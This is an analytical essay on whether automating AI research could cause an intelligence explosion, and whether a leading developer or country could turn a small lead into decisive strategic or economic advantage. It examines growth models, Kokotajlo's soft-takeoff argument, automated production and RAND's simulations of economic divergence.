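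Automated research could provide a very large workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's, and that OpenAI would use all its computing power for research.

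Suppose one developer is *L* months ahead of another, and the capability of both doubles every *D* months. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable. A six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Faster progress therefore gives the leader a much larger advantage to use during the same six months.

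The meaning of a factor of 64 depends on how capability is measured. If capability means efficiency, the leader can run 64 times as many copies of an equally good AI system on the same chips. That would be an enormous advantage in research but would not give the leader 64 times as many missiles. Other measures have no natural scale. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in rating points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

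### The condition for acceleration

For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to add researchers faster than discoveries become harder to make. Chan and colleagues model this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *dA/dt* is how fast it improves, and *E* is the amount of effective research labour from people or AI systems. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra labour helps. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed workforce, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^*β*.

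Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

(1/*A*) × *dA/dt* = *k*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

The growth rate rises as *A* rises only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. If it is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, growth slows down. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*, so his values are not comparable.)

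Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the three areas gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling of *A* takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. At that point, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

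Suppose two developers follow this path six months apart. When the follower starts, the leader's software is about 2.6 times as good as the follower's. Eleven months later it is about 35 times as good, although the follower is still six months behind.

The estimates behind this calculation are weak. For two of the three areas, the 90 percent range for *r* includes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting published authors. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. The average *λ* of 1.40 is a reason to suspect this, since Ord describes *λ* as at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. If *λ* is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If properly correcting for computing power also pushed *r* below 1, progress would never accelerate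 in this model.

Chan and colleagues also list errors in the other direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, even though a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

Eth and Davidson (2025) had already concluded, in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns without additional chips. Both are also among Chan's co-authors, so this is not independent support. They found possible ways around two further obstacles: training a new model takes months, and testing ideas often requires a lot of computing power.

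### Experiments, training time and harder discoveries

Millions of automated researchers would need chips for their experiments. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

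Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow like this. Researchers can already predict some results from very small tests, but the value of some of the best ideas becomes clear only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, greatly improves models trained with a lot of computing power but helps small ones relatively little.

Ord bases his main argument on the time that training takes. He defines the generation time as the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps build. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so when *r* is above 1, *A* reaches infinity on a particular date. Nobody takes this infinity literally, and Ord shows that any minimum generation time removes it, because only a finite number of finite steps fit into a finite period. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has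 a Distribution*, get the same result when each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy.

Growth can still be extremely fast under these conditions. In the scenario Ord considers most plausible, progress speeds up until developers cannot shorten the loop any further, continues at a fast but steady rate, and then levels off. It might level off well short of the limits of intelligence, for example because of the hardware or the training data.

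The advantage a lead gives also depends on how long each generation of AI takes to develop. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If each generation takes three months, a six-month lead is two generations, and each would have to make AI eight times as capable for the leader's AI to be 64 times as capable as its rival's. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, which may shorten each generation, but it is unclear how far such improvements can go.

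A lead can become more valuable even if *r* is below 1. Ord notes that if automation made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, the world would still make a decade of progress each year. A six-month lead would then be worth five years of progress at the old pace. The value of *r* matters more for how long such a speed-up would last.

If progress levelled off, it would help the follower. If both developers are approaching the same limit, the one six months behind reaches it six months later, unless the leader has used its advantage to stop it.

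The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that acceleration would last long enough to matter. Rendall and colleagues cite his *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) as perhaps one of the strongest critiques of that hypothesis. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess.

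Ord's observation that linear progress in rating points is exponential progress in odds weakens Thorstad's point about chess. The exponent *β* in the growth equation is meant to capture Thorstad's point about ideas. But economists have checked such models mainly against growth of a few percent a year. Applying them to growth of several hundred percent requires the same exponents to hold far outside the data, and Thorstad is right that a claim this strong needs better evidence. However, a lead could become much more valuable after only a few rapid doublings, which is a weaker claim than the one he disputes.

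Some research tasks may also resist automation. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth could still become explosive if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

### How far automation had gone by October 2026

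Most of the evidence comes from the companies that are automating their own research. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. It also tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work itself and people supervise only at a high level. That share rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

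Neither figure measures how fast research is going. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74 percent as long as before, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. By the same reasoning, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90 percent of the work instantly. Claude's share might also have risen partly because it does extra work that nobody would have done before.

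On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

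OpenAI also measured 3.1 workdays of AI running time for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August. Li and colleagues point out that running time is not the same as effective research labour, the *E* in the equation. OpenAI acknowledges that growth in its computing power makes the figures harder to interpret, and that human guidance remains important.

Outside tests suggest that AI systems are better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to Claude Opus 4.8. The AI did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A check using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

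Two papers are a small sample, and other tests have gone better. Chan and colleagues cite an AI system that produced a better solution to a safety research problem than human experts did, and another that wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review at a conference workshop, though workshops can have lower standards. AI systems seem to do best when they can quickly test whether an answer is right, but someone still has to check the work. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and a day later it withdrew three because of a sign error.

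The most quoted trend is in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, estimates that this length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI systems could do projects that take people several months. But Ord notes that METR's tasks take people 16 hours at most and cover a fairly narrow range. A system that could do such tasks at any length might still lack other abilities, such as creativity or learning from experience.

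Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Many technologies help improve themselves without meeting this standard. Drawing on this work, Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close.

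According to a METR note (2026), people define "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. Some of the apparent disagreement over forecasts may come from this. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. Ord told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that self-improvement probably will not set off an intelligence explosion. Both could be right, because AI might do all the research without progress accelerating.

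If progress does accelerate, other governments may be slow to notice. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer would have to see to distinguish acceleration from steady growth. When each improvement is small, the minimum is about

(12*z*²)^(1/3) × *ℓ*^(−2/3),

where *z* is 1.64 for a 5 percent error rate and *ℓ* is roughly the proportion by which each improvement speeds up research. If each improvement makes software 10 percent better, the values of *λ* and *β* above imply an *ℓ* of about 0.037. The observer would then need to see about 29 improvements, by which time the software would be about 16 times as good as at the start. Even this assumes that the observer sees every improvement and knows the original pace. A foreign government would mostly see product releases and whatever its spies could find.

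In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they want companies to publish more about how they automate research. They accept there is evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but think it is much less clear how much this will speed up AI progress.

### Kokotajlo's argument

A lead might become decisive even if progress is gradual and many developers take part. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought there would still be at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

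He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the leading state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten every country of 1910 combined. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

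Kokotajlo then argued that a project could keep such a lead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world. It could use every public discovery while keeping its own secret, so it would always know more than its rivals. Spies and departing employees would still leak some ideas, but he did not expect leaks to speed up as much as research, because the people and institutions would be much the same. He also argued that the leader would not have to sell its discoveries quickly, since investors already supported AI companies that lost money for years.

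The comparison with 1910 assumes a lead in every technology at once, along with the factories and armies to use it. Leads of about 30 years in single technologies, such as the American lead in stealth aircraft, have been less decisive. Kokotajlo also overstated the example in which the leader's advantage shrinks to six months. He equated this with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. Much of that range is below the 30 years his argument depends on.

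He considered whether the other countries could unite and shut the leader out of their research. He thought sharing AI research within a coalition would be harder than trading within one, because research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a coalition that succeeded would be another project that might gain a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo himself later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that his original argument was wrong because of a more serious mistake: he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The rival is then one year behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas in about five weeks. The leader would then need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

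He compared this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with two projects if each relies only on its own discoveries. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars forward. The distance between them grows only slightly, and the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind.

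The leader's advantage therefore depends heavily on how much of the field's progress it makes in secret. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage, even in a takeoff lasting several years. Secrecy has increased since he first wrote. Fist and colleagues note that in 2020 OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-3, while developers now disclose very little. If AI systems inside a few companies do most of the research, the leader's secret share could grow further. Open-weight models and departing researchers would tend to reduce that share.

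A reader of Kokotajlo's review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. If so, the leader could become more dangerous even as its lead in time shrank, as long as it kept adding secret ideas faster than its rivals did.

### How automation could help the follower

Stealing the leader's weights would still close the gap at once, whether the leader was ahead by a factor of 2 or 64. The stolen model could also do research, so the thief would gain some of the leader's research capacity as well as its product.

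With fewer chips than the leader, the thief would improve the stolen software more slowly. In the growth equation, a developer with the leader's software and a sixteenth of its computing power has a sixteenth of the research labour, so its software improves 16^*λ* times as slowly, which is 16 times if *λ* is 1 and four times if *λ* is one half. Chinese developers, who have roughly that share of American computing power, have kept up much better than the equation predicts, partly because it leaves out what they learn from others. People also still do much of the research, so its pace does not yet depend mainly on chips. If AI took over that work, a follower with talented staff but few chips might lose ground.

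Automation could also make rediscovery cheaper. Once a follower knows that the leader has solved a problem, it can set many automated researchers to work on finding its own solution. It may not have to build them, since it can rent them from another developer or download an open-weight model. They are also becoming much cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware.

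A leader may also deliberately give up part of its lead to work on safety. Fist and colleagues propose that, if automated research became too dangerous, the government encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer. Like Aschenbrenner, they want a longer American lead over China to allow time for this, though they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

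Suppose a leader with a six-month lead stops for three months while its rival carries on. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's advantage falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the advantage falls from a factor of 64 to 8. The pause shortens the lead by three months in both cases, but a leader that measures its security by the gap in capability will be much more reluctant to stop when progress is fast. Stopping may also be most useful then, because people have less time to find problems in each new system before it helps build the next one.

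The leader would find it easier to stop if its rival did too. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo and several co-authors now propose that the United States and China delay superintelligence by being very open with each other about their AI research. That would help each country see whether the other was racing ahead and make it harder for either to stockpile secret ideas.

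## How automated production could turn a lead into economic dominance

A research lead adds little to a country's strength until the country uses it to build something. In 1944 Germany brought into service the Me 262, the first jet fighter to see regular combat, and the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Its Tiger I tank could destroy an American Sherman from distances at which the Sherman could not damage it. But Germany built only about 1,400 Me 262s and 1,350 Tiger Is, while the United States built about 49,000 Shermans.

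American factories needed several years to reach such numbers. Richard Overy's *Why the Allies Won* (1995) puts American aircraft production at about 12,800 in 1940 and 96,300 in 1944, when Germany made 39,800. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the wartime surge in demand and 2.8-fold a year after it, doubling about every eight months. Production of synthetic rubber, which the United States needed after Japan captured the plantations of Southeast Asia, grew 4.65-fold a year but took four years to become a large industry.

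Factors other than output also mattered. Germany made more aircraft in 1944 than ever before, but it was short of fuel and trained pilots, and the Soviets were destroying much of the German army in the east. German jets and missiles also came late in the war, and a larger or earlier lead might have counted for more.

The supply of workers limited the American expansion. The United States had about eight million unemployed people in 1940 and fewer than one million in 1944, when factories and the armed forces competed for the same workers. Raising a new generation of workers takes about twenty years, while building another tank factory takes a year or so.

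### Machines that build machines

An automated production base would remove that limit. It consists of factories, mines and power plants that robots and AI can run and expand with little human labour. Its growth rate would depend on how quickly the whole stock of machines could copy itself.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that such an economy could double its output roughly every year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry owns. A textbook version of the calculation is

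*x* = *Ax* + (*δ* + *g*)*Bx*.

Here *x* is each industry's output, *A* is the materials the industries use up, and *B* is the machines and buildings they need. A share *δ* of those machines and buildings wears out each year. The remaining output goes into new capacity, and solving for *g* gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together. Robots and computer chips replace workers, and the economy produces them like any other equipment. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely affect the growth rate.

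Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment.

The estimate assumes no new science, and Binder thinks better production methods would speed up growth. But it assumes AI that can do all the work people do in these industries, and he says current systems are not close. The estimate measures physical output, which is not the same as GDP because prices would change enormously. In *AI industrial takeoff*, his longer derivation, he acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth.

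Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, and thinks it could eventually double in weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between him and the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. The last phase needs technology that nobody has, so weekly doubling is much more speculative than yearly doubling.

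### Construction, parts, energy and permits

Growth would be slower in the first few years because there are not yet enough factories that make robots. In Binder's simulation of the transition, the economy as a whole takes several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, and 6 to 9 at best. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Humanoids need precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current output of these gears would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of them were used for humanoids.

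Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Running around the clock, ten million robots could work as many hours as about 42 million people, a little over 1 percent of the world's workforce. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years. Much of the difference may arise because Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build other robots.

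Raw materials seem less restrictive. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output in Binder's automated economy, so even a large rise in mineral prices would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs.

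Permits could cause longer delays. Binder argues that a ban would not last, because any country that allowed robot factories would soon be far richer than those that did not. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with him, reports that his estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. That may be true of the world as a whole, but the first country to allow rapid construction might not be the leader in AI.

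According to Binder, a two-year head start gives the leader four times the follower's production. This comes from the earlier formula 2^(*L*/*D*), with a lead of 24 months and a doubling time of 12 months. But if the follower then grows at the same rate, the leader stays four times as large. To become nearly the whole world economy, the leader would have to keep growing faster than everyone else.

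### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether a leading country could use automated production to become economically dominant. The country would then gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would attack first, and calls the work speculative and tentative.

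The simplest case needs only a difference in growth rates. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, takes 3 percent a year as normal world growth since 1900 and calls 30 percent "explosive". Suppose a country that produces a quarter of world output grows at 30 percent while the rest grows at 3 percent. It passes all the others combined after *n* years, where

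0.25 × 1.3^*n* = 0.75 × 1.03^*n*.

The answer is ln 3 / ln(1.3/1.03), or about 4.7 years. It would take about 14 years to reach 90 percent of world output.

Davidson's main argument needs a stronger assumption, which is that larger economies grow faster. He illustrates it with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *kY*, so it rises as output rises. Suppose one country starts twice as large as another and grows at 4 percent a year, which means the smaller one grows at 2 percent. After 20 years the larger country is six times the size of the smaller, and after 24 years it is 26 times the size. A year later the equation gives it infinite output, so it is useful only for the period before that.

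The two arguments differ mainly on whether a larger automated economy grows at a faster rate. In Binder's calculation, a small automated economy doubles as quickly as a large one. Davidson's argument requires the larger economy to double sooner, for example because it can put more automated researchers to work on better technology. That advantage would be much weaker if smaller economies could copy that technology.

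### Trade, capital flows and imitation

If countries trade freely, the growth of each depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it excluded other countries from trade, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can safely exclude the rest.

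He thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and by his estimate a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. But Britain's rise took more than a century, and during much of that time it sold machinery and railways to countries that later overtook it.

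No country makes everything it needs, and the chip industry shows how costly it would be to separate from trading partners. Davidson suggests that the leader could decouple gradually, or threaten to decouple to get better terms. If output were doubling every year, a large loss of output would set the leader back only a year or two. This assumes that the leader could quickly rebuild the missing industries, including the knowledge that a company such as ASML has accumulated over decades.

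Capital flows would have mixed effects. Foreign investors would put money into the fastest-growing economy, which would help it grow but give them part ownership. The leader's companies would also build factories abroad, where there are workers, machines and spare energy. Davidson gives the example of American AI instructing German workers to build robots in German factories. American companies might own those factories or take most of the profit, but the machines would be in Germany, and its government could tax or seize them.

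Davidson considers imitation the strongest objection, since rivals could copy the leader's robots as well as its AI. Blocking this would require a large government effort against the interests of companies that wanted to sell abroad. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets. That might protect a laboratory's secrets, but it would not stop rivals from copying a product that thousands of foreign customers owned.

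In the worked example, the leader's share of world output depends on how soon other countries can grow as fast. If they matched its 30 percent growth after three years, the leader's share would stop at about 40 percent. If the leader doubled its output every year, it could pass the rest of the world in about 20 months, but a seven-month lead would take it only from a quarter of world output to a third. To go further, the leader would have to keep others from growing as fast once they had comparable AI.

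A bloc that excluded everyone else would also set a precedent. If 51 members of a group of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Some countries might therefore refuse to join. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

Growth on Earth must eventually slow, which would let others catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might take 90 percent of the sun's energy and keep its position permanently. He is unsure whether a country with a much smaller lead could take nearly everything, and other countries would have good reason to stop it.

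Davidson also considers a single company that buys $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. It would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion, but he expected each doubling to take about a year. He thought this unlikely, though he later found it more plausible if very rapid progress in software came first. The company would also need its government to leave it alone.

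### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson asks whether one country could outgrow all the others. A decisive economic advantage, as RAND uses the term, requires only that the leader pull away from a particular follower. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models this process for two countries or blocs.

The model tracks four gaps between them: technology (Δ*x*), deployment (Δ*z*), hardware (Δ*h*) and capital per person (Δ*κ*). Technology means how productive workers and AI are when used, while deployment means how much AI adds to the labour force. The gaps are logarithms, so zero means equality and 4.6 means the leader has 100 times as much. The gap in income per person is

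Δ*y* = *α*Δ*κ* + (1 − *α*)(Δ*x* + Δ*z*),

where *α*, capital's share of income, is 0.3.

Three equations describe how the other gaps change. Some of the letters have different meanings here from those in the equation for automated research.

*d*Δ*x*/*dt* = *φ* + *λ*₁Δ*x* + *β*Δ*z̄*

*d*Δ*z*/*dt* = *ξ* + *ρ*Δ*x* + *λ*₂Δ*z* − *τ*(Δ*z* − Δ*h*)⁺

*d*Δ*h*/*dt* = *ψ* + *μ*Δ*y* + *λ*₃Δ*h*

The terms *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* are temporary head starts. Each *λ* measures how a gap affects its own growth. If *λ* is negative, the gap tends to close, as rivals copy technology or build their own data centres. At a value of −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. If *λ*₁ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, and the technology gap widens by itself.

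The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (*β*), and better AI is worth using more widely (*ρ*). Higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*). If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, the leader lacks the machines to run all the AI it wants, and *τ* measures how strongly this shortage limits deployment. The plus sign means this term is zero when there is enough hardware. Δ*z̄* is the smaller of Δ*z* and Δ*h*, because only AI that runs produces experience.

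### When a gap closes and when it widens

Once the head starts have ended, the outcome depends on the connections between the gaps. If capital adjusts quickly and there is enough hardware, the gaps close only when

*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ < 0 and *λ*₁*λ*₂ > *βρ*.

Suppose *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both −0.2, so each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. If *β* and *ρ* are both above 0.2, their product exceeds *λ*₁*λ*₂, which is 0.04, and the gaps widen anyway because deployment and technology reinforce each other faster than the follower can catch up. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it requires no intelligence explosion.

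He distinguishes four cases, according to how quickly investment responds and whether hardware is short:

| | Enough hardware | Hardware shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Gaps close if *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ < 0 and *λ*₁*λ*₂ > *βρ* | Gaps close if *λ*₁ + *λ*₃ + *μ* < 0 and *λ*₁(*λ*₃ + *μ*) > *βμ* |
| Capital adjusts slowly | Same conditions, but income gaps take longer to appear | Gaps close if technology, hardware and capital together dampen one another |

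With a hardware shortage, *τ* must also exceed *λ*₂, as it always does for the values Sytsma uses. A shortage usually slows the leader but can also protect its lead. If the leader spends its extra income on hardware and learns from running more AI, it can keep widening the gap while the follower cannot afford to keep up.

When capital adjusts quickly and costs the same in both economies, Δ*κ* and the income gap both equal Δ*x* + Δ*z*. Slow capital adjustment gives the follower more time but cannot by itself stop an unstable gap from widening.

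Sytsma uses four invented examples, called archetypes, to show the possible results. Each covers 20 years, begins with head starts of 0.5 that last six months, and assumes that capital adjusts quickly.

| Archetype | *λ*₁ | *λ*₂ and *λ*₃ | *β* | *ρ* | *μ* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Return to equality |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Lasting but limited lead |
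| Development flywheel | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | Extreme divergence |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Extreme divergence |

The stable gap depends on a shortage of hardware. With plenty of hardware, the gap would widen because *βρ* (0.08) exceeds *λ*₁*λ*₂ (0.0225). With a shortage, the gap eventually closes because *λ*₁(*λ*₃ + *μ*) (0.015) exceeds *βμ* (0.01). The development flywheel meets neither condition for closing the gap.

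### Calibrating the self-improvement term

The most important number in the simulations is *λ*₁. Its lower limit, −0.30, comes from studies of how quickly research loses value, which commonly assume a loss of about 15 percent a year. The upper limit has no historical precedent, so Sytsma derives it from Eth and Davidson's work on a software intelligence explosion.

AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of ln 2/0.5, or about 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automation makes progress four times as fast, which adds three times the current rate. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy's technology and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader. The leader's share of the gain is then 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53 a year, which he rounds down to 0.5. Studies of AI progress give some support for the one-half figure,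 but the one-quarter figure is a guess.

The last step is also questionable. The calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, a constant 0.5 or so a year. But the model multiplies *λ*₁ by the existing gap, so the speed rises as the gap grows. The two speeds are equal only when Δ*x* is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. A constant advantage in research speed would fit better in *φ*, where it would widen the gap steadily for as long as it lasted.

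### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of fast or slow capital and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. For each run, he drew most parameters independently from ranges in which every value was equally likely. The ranges were −0.30 to 0.50 for *λ*₁ and 0 to 1 for *β* and *ρ*. He followed each run for 20 years and recorded whether the income gap reached 100-fold, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year.

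| Length of head start | Gaps close, fast capital | Gaps close, slow capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, 16 to 38 percent of the total, the system was unstable but the income gap stayed below 100-fold. On average, the leader in these runs was only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. Sytsma's definition still counts these outcomes as decisive economic advantages, although to most governments they would look much like ordinary economic leadership.

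A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had almost no effect on how often gaps closed, because the conditions for closing in the equations do not include the head start. A short lead can therefore matter a great deal in a system that is already unstable.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive *λ*₁. Another 80 depended on reinvesting income in hardware, and only two on the development flywheel alone. Those with a positive *λ*₁ took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others usually took longer.

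Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and research. Depending on its strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 30 to 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 3 to 12 percent of cases with one. "Ecosystem containment", which limits where the leader can sell and use its AI, prevented the gap in 10 to 19 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion and in under 1 percent with one.

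Medium denial lowers *λ*₁ by only 0.04, so it has little effect when *λ*₁ is 0.3. This result shows that weak restrictions fail against strong self-improvement, but it doesn't apply to a policy that could stop the research itself. Acting earlier helped in most of the tests. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if it began early, though a follower acting that soon would have less evidence that anything was wrong.

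### How far to trust the results

As Sytsma warns, the percentages are not probabilities. Most of the headline result comes from the range he had to guess for *λ*₁. He drew *λ*₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5 percent of draws, and a positive *λ*₁ makes the system unstable throughout his ranges. With an upper limit of 0.10, only 25 percent of draws would have been positive.

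About 78 percent of the runs with a positive *λ*₁ reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. In this model, extreme dominance is therefore possible but unusual without self-improving AI. Hardware limits explain much of the difference. The product *βρ* exceeds every possible negative-feedback product *λ*₁*λ*₂ in about 65 percent of draws, because the ranges for *β* and *ρ* are so wide, but the flywheel soon runs short of machines.

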